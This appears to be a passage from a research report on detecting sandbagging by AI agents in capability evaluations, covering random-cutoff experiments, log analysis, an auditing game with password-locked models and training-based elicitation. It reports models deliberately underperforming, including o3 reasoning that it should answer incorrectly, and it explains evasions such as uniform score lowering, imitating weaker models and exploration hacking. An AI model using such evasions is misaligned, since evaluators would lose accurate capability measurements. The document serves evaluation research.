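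### Changing the stated cutoff at random

A controlled experiment can test whether a cutoff affects an agent's scores, without the evaluator having to guess how the scores would be distributed if it didn't. The evaluator randomly assigns each run a low or high cutoff, states it in the agent's instructions along with what will happen if the agent reaches it, and keeps everything else the same. If the agent is doing its best regardless of the cutoff, the two groups should have the same average score. Plateaus, crowded leaderboards and awkwardly shaped distributions affect both groups equally. If scores are lower when the stated cutoff is lower, the cutoff is influencing the agent's work.

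Dube and colleagues similarly used an experiment to test one possible reason for round-number wages, that workers see $10.00 as much better than $9.99. They offered randomly chosen wages for the same online task and found no sudden increase in willingness to work at round numbers. They concluded that the explanation lay with employers, which a plot of existing wages could not have shown.

The number of runs needed in each group depends on how far the agent's results move:

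$$n = \frac{2(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.5^2} \approx 63$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the group averages, in standard deviations of a single run. The two $z$ values correspond to the usual 5% risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test and 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a shift of half a standard deviation therefore takes about 63 runs per group.

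An evaluator could also run this experiment with pass-or-fail verdicts by grading both groups against one fixed line, but would need more runs. In the table, half the runs in the better group reach that line.

| Shift in results | Runs per group, continuous scores | Runs per group, pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 16 | 29 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 63 | 102 |
| 0.25 standard deviations | 252 | 398 |

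On RE-Bench, nine runs of each task at each cutoff would give 63 runs per group. The 126 runs would take about 1,000 hours at eight hours each, and the same number on MLE-bench would take about 3,000 GPU-hours. Drawing the cutoffs separately within each task keeps differences in difficulty from affecting the comparison. The result would still apply mainly to the tasks in the experiment, because an agent might respond to a cutoff on one kind of task and ignore it on another.

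Testing two cutoffs may not be enough. Claude Opus 5's score did not fall when Gan and colleagues requested 80% or 60% of its ability, only when they requested 40%. An experiment that compared only the first two levels would have found no response. Testing four or five levels makes the evaluator less likely to miss a sudden change, although each new level needs its own runs.

An agent that stops once it has passed will also score higher when the stated cutoff is higher, because it has to work for longer. The evaluator can distinguish the two behaviors by checking whether scores fall just above the stated cutoff, as they would if the agent stopped after passing, or just below it, as they would if the agent aimed to fail. A second experiment can keep the cutoff fixed and vary the stated consequence of passing. The evaluator tells the agent in half the runs that a pass will lead to restrictions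 on the model, and in the other half that it will have no effect. An agent that only wants to finish has no reason to treat these differently, so lower scores when the instructions mention restrictions would be more direct evidence of sandbagging.

Even a clear result could have two interpretations. An agent that doesn't believe the stated cutoff may ignore it and aim below the real medal threshold, which it could know from its training data. The experiment would then find no difference although the agent was sandbagging. The experiment could also find a difference because the agent responds to an explicit warning about restrictions, even if it does its best on an ordinary benchmark that mentions none.

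### Underperformance that leaves no bunch

An agent can fall below a cutoff without any of its results piling up there. If an honest agent's scores have the distribution $f(x)$ and another agent lowers every score by the same amount $a$, the second agent's distribution is

$$g(x) = f(x + a)$$

This is the same curve moved to the left. If the honest curve has no jump, neither does the new one.

On METR's kernel task, for example, if every kernel an agent submitted ran 20% slower than its best, each score would fall by about 0.17 on the logarithmic scale. An agent capable of averaging 0.75 would average 0.58, below the human average of 0.64. Its scores would still vary from run to run as usual, and the evaluator would see an ordinary agent that was slightly worse than the human experts.

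The random-cutoff test doesn't depend on scores clustering, so it can detect an agent that lowers its results more when the stated cutoff is lower. But if the agent lowers its results by the same amount whatever the stated cutoff, the two groups have the same average and the test can't detect it.

An agent that aims for a weaker model's level is even harder to detect. If its scores had exactly the same distribution as those of an honest weaker model, no analysis of the scores could distinguish the two, however many runs there were. Exact imitation is probably difficult, since the agent would have to match the weaker model's average on each task, the spread of its results and how often it fails completely. In Gan and colleagues' experiment, the model trained to imitate a weaker one solved too many of the hardest questions. They could see this because they had its answers to many questions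 of measured difficulty. A RE-Bench run produces a single score, and an evaluator with eight runs of each task would have only a rough estimate of the weaker model's expected results.

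## What else should evaluators record and check?

A final score describes only the last file or program an agent submits. Over a 24-hour run, the agent may have trained dozens of models and abandoned some of them. Two agents with the same score can leave very different records, and an agent that matches a weaker agent's results may have worked differently.

### A run whose best result is not its submission

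Suppose an agent works on Jigsaw, where bronze requires an AUC of 0.9864. The evaluator saves every set of predictions and grades them all after the run. The agent never sees these grades, only its own estimates from data it has set aside.

| Hour | Model | Agent's own estimate | Score on the hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Small text model | 0.9791 | 0.9785 |
| 6 | Larger text model | 0.9858 | 0.9852 |
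| 9 | Average of three models | 0.9868 | 0.9871 |
| 11 | Average with tuned weights | 0.9875 | 0.9861 |

The agent submits the last set of predictions and stops with 13 hours left. It misses bronze by 0.0003, although two hours earlier it had predictions good enough for silver.

This looks suspicious, but the agent submitted the predictions that its own estimates ranked highest. It probably tuned the weights on the same examples it used to measure the result, which made the estimate too high. Overfitting of this kind would not explain a decision to submit the hour-6 model, because the agent had already measured two better ones. The evaluator can split the gap between the best result and the submission accordingly:

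$$x_{\text{best}} - x_{\text{sub}} = (x_{\text{best}} - x_{\text{val}}) + (x_{\text{val}} - x_{\text{sub}})$$

All three quantities are scores on the hidden test. $x_{\text{sub}}$ is the score of the submission, $x_{\text{best}}$ is the score of the best set of predictions in the record, and $x_{\text{val}}$ is the score of the set that the agent's own estimates ranked highest. In the run above, the whole gap of 0.0010 comes from the first bracket, which measures poor model selection. If the agent had submitted the hour-6 model, the gap would have been 0.0019, and 0.0009 of it would have come from the second bracket because the agent would have gone against its own estimates.

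Even that can have an innocent explanation. A crash may have left an old file in place of a new one, or the agent may have distrusted an estimate that seemed too good. Evaluators should be able to find a crash in the log, but they may not find the agent's reason for distrusting an estimate.

Luck also makes the first bracket larger. If ten sets of predictions are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.002, the best will score about 0.003 above their average. An honest agent's record will therefore often contain a set that scores better than the one it submitted. To remove most of this effect, the evaluator can pick the best set using half of the hidden test examples and compare it with the submission on the other half. This works for Jigsaw but not for a competition with three test images.

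In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) measured the gap in hidden-test performance between an agent's best submission and the one with the best validation score. They used 29 MLE-bench competitions and agents built on the open model GLM 5.2. The gap was 6.8 percentile points when the agent made separate attempts of up to six hours each, and 1.9 points when it worked in a single 24-hour session. They suggest the gap was smaller in the long session because the agent used one validation procedure throughout, which made its estimates easier to compare.

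The gap was even larger when three agents worked in parallel and sent each other messages. On 14 competitions, they won medals in 33% of attempts, but would have won them in 53% if they had always submitted their best result. Nothing in the study suggests these agents were holding back, so an evaluator needs to know the usual gap for a scaffold before treating a large one as a warning.

### Unused time and abandoned work

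The 13 unused hours in the invented run are weak evidence too. Agents often stopped early in two of the scaffolds tested on MLE-bench in 2024, some within minutes. Chan and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a second GPU. Its medal rate was 10.2%, compared with 8.7% on the standard machine, a difference within the margin of error. In the logs they read, the agent never tried to use the extra GPU.

Early stopping is easy to test, because the evaluator can tell the agent to continue. Brilliantov and colleagues send their single-session agent a short prompt to keep working whenever it ends its turn. If the Jigsaw agent reached 0.9870 after such a prompt, the evaluator would know that 0.9861 was too low an estimate of its ability, whatever the reason it stopped. However, most systems in Brilliantov and colleagues' comparison made most of their progress in the first five to ten hours and improved only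 in occasional jumps after that, so an agent that stops at hour 11 would usually have gained little by continuing.

An agent's abandoned work can reveal ability that its score doesn't reflect. Suppose an agent trains a large model for an hour, sees its loss falling steadily, then deletes it and returns to a small one. It may have calculated that the training wouldn't finish in time. The evaluator can restore the code, let the training finish and grade the result. If the large model would have finished within the time limit and easily won a medal, the agent's score understates what it could do. This test wouldn't show why the agent dropped the model, since agents also abandon good ideas for bad reasons.

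Finishing abandoned experiments takes computing time, and someone has to choose which ones to finish. The method also depends on the agent having started a good approach, because evaluators can't restore one it never tried.

### Reading the log

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* recommends recording everything the agent received, each step it took, and the grader's instructions and decision. The log should include the grading because grading errors are a common cause of low scores. For instance, a scoring bug in METR's HCAST tasks led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance.

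The paper's case study is τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 simulated customer-service tasks, half of which contained errors or ambiguities. Removing the flawed tasks raised the share that a model solved in all of five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 models. The search for these errors began with tasks that almost no agent solved and that stronger agents failed relatively more often. Strong models that failed on purpose would produce the same pattern, so a person has to check the task before blaming the model.

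Sometimes a model states its intent directly in the log. In one test, o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well in physics and concluded, "So we should intentionally answer incorrectly." Evaluators can easily catch a model that writes this down, but a log without such a statement is much weaker evidence that the model is honest.

Long logs are expensive to read, so evaluators usually give them to another language model, which also makes mistakes. The paper recommends comparing the model's labels with human ones on logs that weren't used to write the labelling rules. It argues that reading logs is still cheaper than running more agents, because the model reads each log only a few times. It also advises counting how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. If an agent abandons promising models as often in runs that win bronze as in runs that just miss it, that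 behaviour doesn't explain the misses.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) distinguishes between exploring existing logs and creating new ones to answer a specific question. Anyone who searches hundreds of logs for signs of sandbagging will find odd behaviour somewhere, so deciding what would count as evidence and then looking for it in new runs is more convincing. The paper also records that its example agents knew they were solving cybersecurity tasks but had not been told explicitly that this was an evaluation. This matters for sandbagging because an agent's reason to hold back may depend on what it has been told.

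### The auditing game

In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, used a game to test how well people can detect sandbagging when they have transcripts, model weights and several weeks of working time. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless a password appeared in the prompt. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were or how the red team had trained them.

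The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits, to see whether the blue team would mistake them for sandbagging. The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase and 80 for the second, and could train the models only in the second. The last two columns of the table give the blue team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
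|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest, with many double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests by imitating a smaller model | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on a hacking test, with many double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was sandbagging on most of the tests. Gan and colleagues' trained model was detectable because it favoured one answer letter, whereas the blue team found no suspicious pattern in Cedar's results.

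The honest models looked worse. Yew repeated commands that had already failed, which is normal for a small model, but its padding made the team expect more of it. An AI agent that the team used to read transcripts took Baobab's 49.9% on a science test as a possible sign of calibration because it was so close to 50%, but Baobab was honest and the score was a coincidence. Evaluators can easily make the same mistake when they find a score just below a cutoff.

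The researchers studied ten detection methods during the game and in experiments afterwards. Reading transcripts, varying the prompt and trying to make the models admit to sandbagging were all unreliable. Probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, did better. The blue team's probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, but double negatives also produced high readings, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to change its verdict.

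Adding random noise to a sandbagging model's weights sometimes improved its score, presumably by disrupting whatever held it back. The noise sometimes also improved the same model's score after the password had unlocked it. The study had only one blue team and ten models, including five from an easier trial game, which is too few to estimate how often any of these methods would work.

### Training on one correct demonstration

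The most successful method was to train the model on a single correct solution. For each test, the blue team chose a task the model had struggled with and trained the model repeatedly on a transcript of a stronger model solving it. Cedar's scores rose so much, and on so many tests, that the team raised its estimate for Cedar from 25% to 96%. The scores even exceeded the level that the password unlocked, although the blue team had no password and so couldn't make that comparison.

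Taylor and colleagues found after the game that training, which the blue team had run out of time to try, would have raised Oak's hacking score by 35 percentage points. Oak's password raised the same score by only 13 points. The improvement from training can therefore greatly overstate how much a model was hiding, because training also teaches the model something or improves it in other ways.

Honest models improved for the same reasons. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and a small model that the team knew to be honest gained 10 points on a reasoning test. A sandbagging model may be hiding only 13 points, so the size of the gain doesn't cleanly separate honest models from sandbagging ones. AISI concludes that this kind of training is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. AISI still wants better detection, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

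For a safety decision, removing the underperformance may be enough. A developer that wants to know whether a model crosses a threshold can train the model first and use the higher score, without knowing why the original score was low. But outside testers often can't train the models they test. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore to full performance than models that sandbag to serve their own goals.

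### Demonstrations for open-ended tasks

Evaluators can train a model on the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, but on METR's kernel task the obvious demonstration is the reference solution, which runs in 1.6 ms. A model trained on it could reproduce it and score 1, whether or not it had been holding back. This happened with tic-tac-toe in the auditing game. The opponent always responded in the same way, so a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves, and most models' scores rose to nearly 100%.

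A reference solution could also limit what the model learns. Suppose a sandbagging model can write a 0.8 ms kernel, which would score 1.64 on the logarithmic scale. After training on the 1.6 ms reference solution, the model might imitate it and score 1. The evaluator would see a large improvement but still underestimate the model's ability.

An evaluator could avoid both problems by giving the demonstration on a different task, such as training an agent on a strong solution to one MLE-bench competition and testing it on the other 74. In the auditing game, this worked for Cedar, where training on a science question improved its score on the hacking test by 17%. But it failed for Oak, which sandbagged only on the hacking test and gained nothing there from training on coding or reasoning. A model that held back on a few selected competitions might likewise gain nothing on them from demonstrations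 on the rest.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The evaluator lets the model try a task many times and rewards it for better results. On open-ended tasks, the raw score can serve as the reward. A continuous, uncapped score works better here than a reward for winning a medal of any colour, because it keeps rewarding faster kernels and lower losses after the model has learned to win bronze.

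This approach takes a lot of agent time, since a thousand eight-hour attempts at one task would add up to 8,000 hours. It also encourages cheating, which METR already sees often on RE-Bench. And it may not work on a determined sandbagger, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs. If a model avoids ever submitting a good kernel, which researchers call exploration hacking, the training has nothing to reward.

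### Judging ability from transcripts

Evaluators can also ignore the score and assess how skilfully the agent worked. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether this is possible when models all get the same questions right. The researchers collected newer models' correct solutions to questions that the three best earlier models had all solved, and tried to predict from them how well the newer models would do on harder questions. Because every solution was correct, the predictions could rely only on how the models had reached their answers.

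The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model decides which of two transcripts shows more ability. For 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026, its average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that every new model was as able as the average earlier one. Simpler methods, such as measuring the length and style of the text or scoring each transcript separately, were not significantly better than that assumption.

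This method could help with an agent that stays below a cutoff. Such an agent might narrowly fail the hard competitions but plan and debug on the easy ones like models that usually win gold. That would give the evaluator a reason to investigate further, without having to regrade the failed runs. The method did best on coding and cybersecurity, the two areas in the study closest to an agent's work.

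However, none of the main experiments included a sandbagging model. Cedar imitated a smaller model so closely that people who read its transcripts for signs of sandbagging found none. An agent like it might imitate a weaker model on easy tasks too.

Pairwise judging also failed when a new kind of model appeared. Judges working from late-2024 models underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models of early 2025 by 2.1 to 3.0 units. On the S-shaped curve that Gan and colleagues used, with a steepness of 1, a model that judges expected to solve a question half the time would solve it 89% to 95% of the time. Underestimating ability is the more dangerous error in a safety test, and it happened here just when ability was rising fastest.

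The judge's error roughly tripled or quadrupled in coding, cybersecurity and science without access to the models' reasoning, which many developers don't release in full. Even without it, the judge's coding predictions for each of six closed models were better than the simple assumption, so outsiders can still learn something from the rest of the transcript.

### Reporting the results

The easiest improvement is to publish the raw score of every run next to its medal or pass mark. Readers can then rescore the runs with a different cutoff. Chan and colleagues report raw scores for each competition as well as the medal rate. Raw scores are hard to interpret without knowing the competition, so most readers will still look only at the headline figure.

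Evaluators should also publish uncapped scores, even if they cap scores before averaging them. Capping the log-ratio at 3, for example, stops a single task from dominating the average, but comparing the best agents requires the values above 3. Uncapped scores will include errors, such as when a kernel seems to take no time because it never did the calculation, so evaluators have to check the extreme scores or label them as unchecked.

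Publishing full logs would let outsiders repeat the checks described above. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* argues that this should be the default for major releases, with restricted access where necessary. Developers may object that logs reveal trade secrets or private data. Logs also contain task solutions, which a later model might learn in training.

A near miss means little without knowing how much scores vary between runs. Brilliantov and colleagues note that MLE-bench results rarely come from more than three runs per competition, and that the advertised difference between two systems can be smaller than the variation between runs. Three runs are also too few to measure that variation well. If scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the value estimated from three runs. With eight runs,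 the range narrows to between two thirds and twice the estimate.

Brilliantov and colleagues put the cost of 24 hours on one A100 GPU at $24 to $85, so repeating all 75 competitions once would cost about $1,800 to $6,400, plus the cost of the model. An evaluator with a limited budget could mainly repeat tasks whose first results fell close to a cutoff. The evaluator should choose those tasks by a rule set in advance and include every run in the average, because repeating only the failures would raise the pass rate by luck.

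Evaluators should also fix cutoffs before testing begins. Otherwise, a developer whose model scores 0.52 can claim afterwards that the threshold was meant to be 0.55. Fixing a cutoff early becomes a problem if the test turns out to be flawed, as half of τ-Bench Airline did. The evaluator then has to change the cutoff or the test openly and report the result under both the old and new versions.

Evaluators should also keep the cutoff from the agent. It is too late to hide MLE-bench's medal cutoffs, but an evaluator could set a private cutoff on the raw scores. To prove later that the cutoff didn't change, the evaluator could give a sealed copy to an outside auditor before the first run. The public can't judge whether the cutoff is sensible until it is published, and the evaluator then needs a new one for the next model. The random-cutoff test needs separate runs because it tells the agent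 where the cutoff is. An agent that doesn't know the cutoff can still stay below it by doing much worse than it could.
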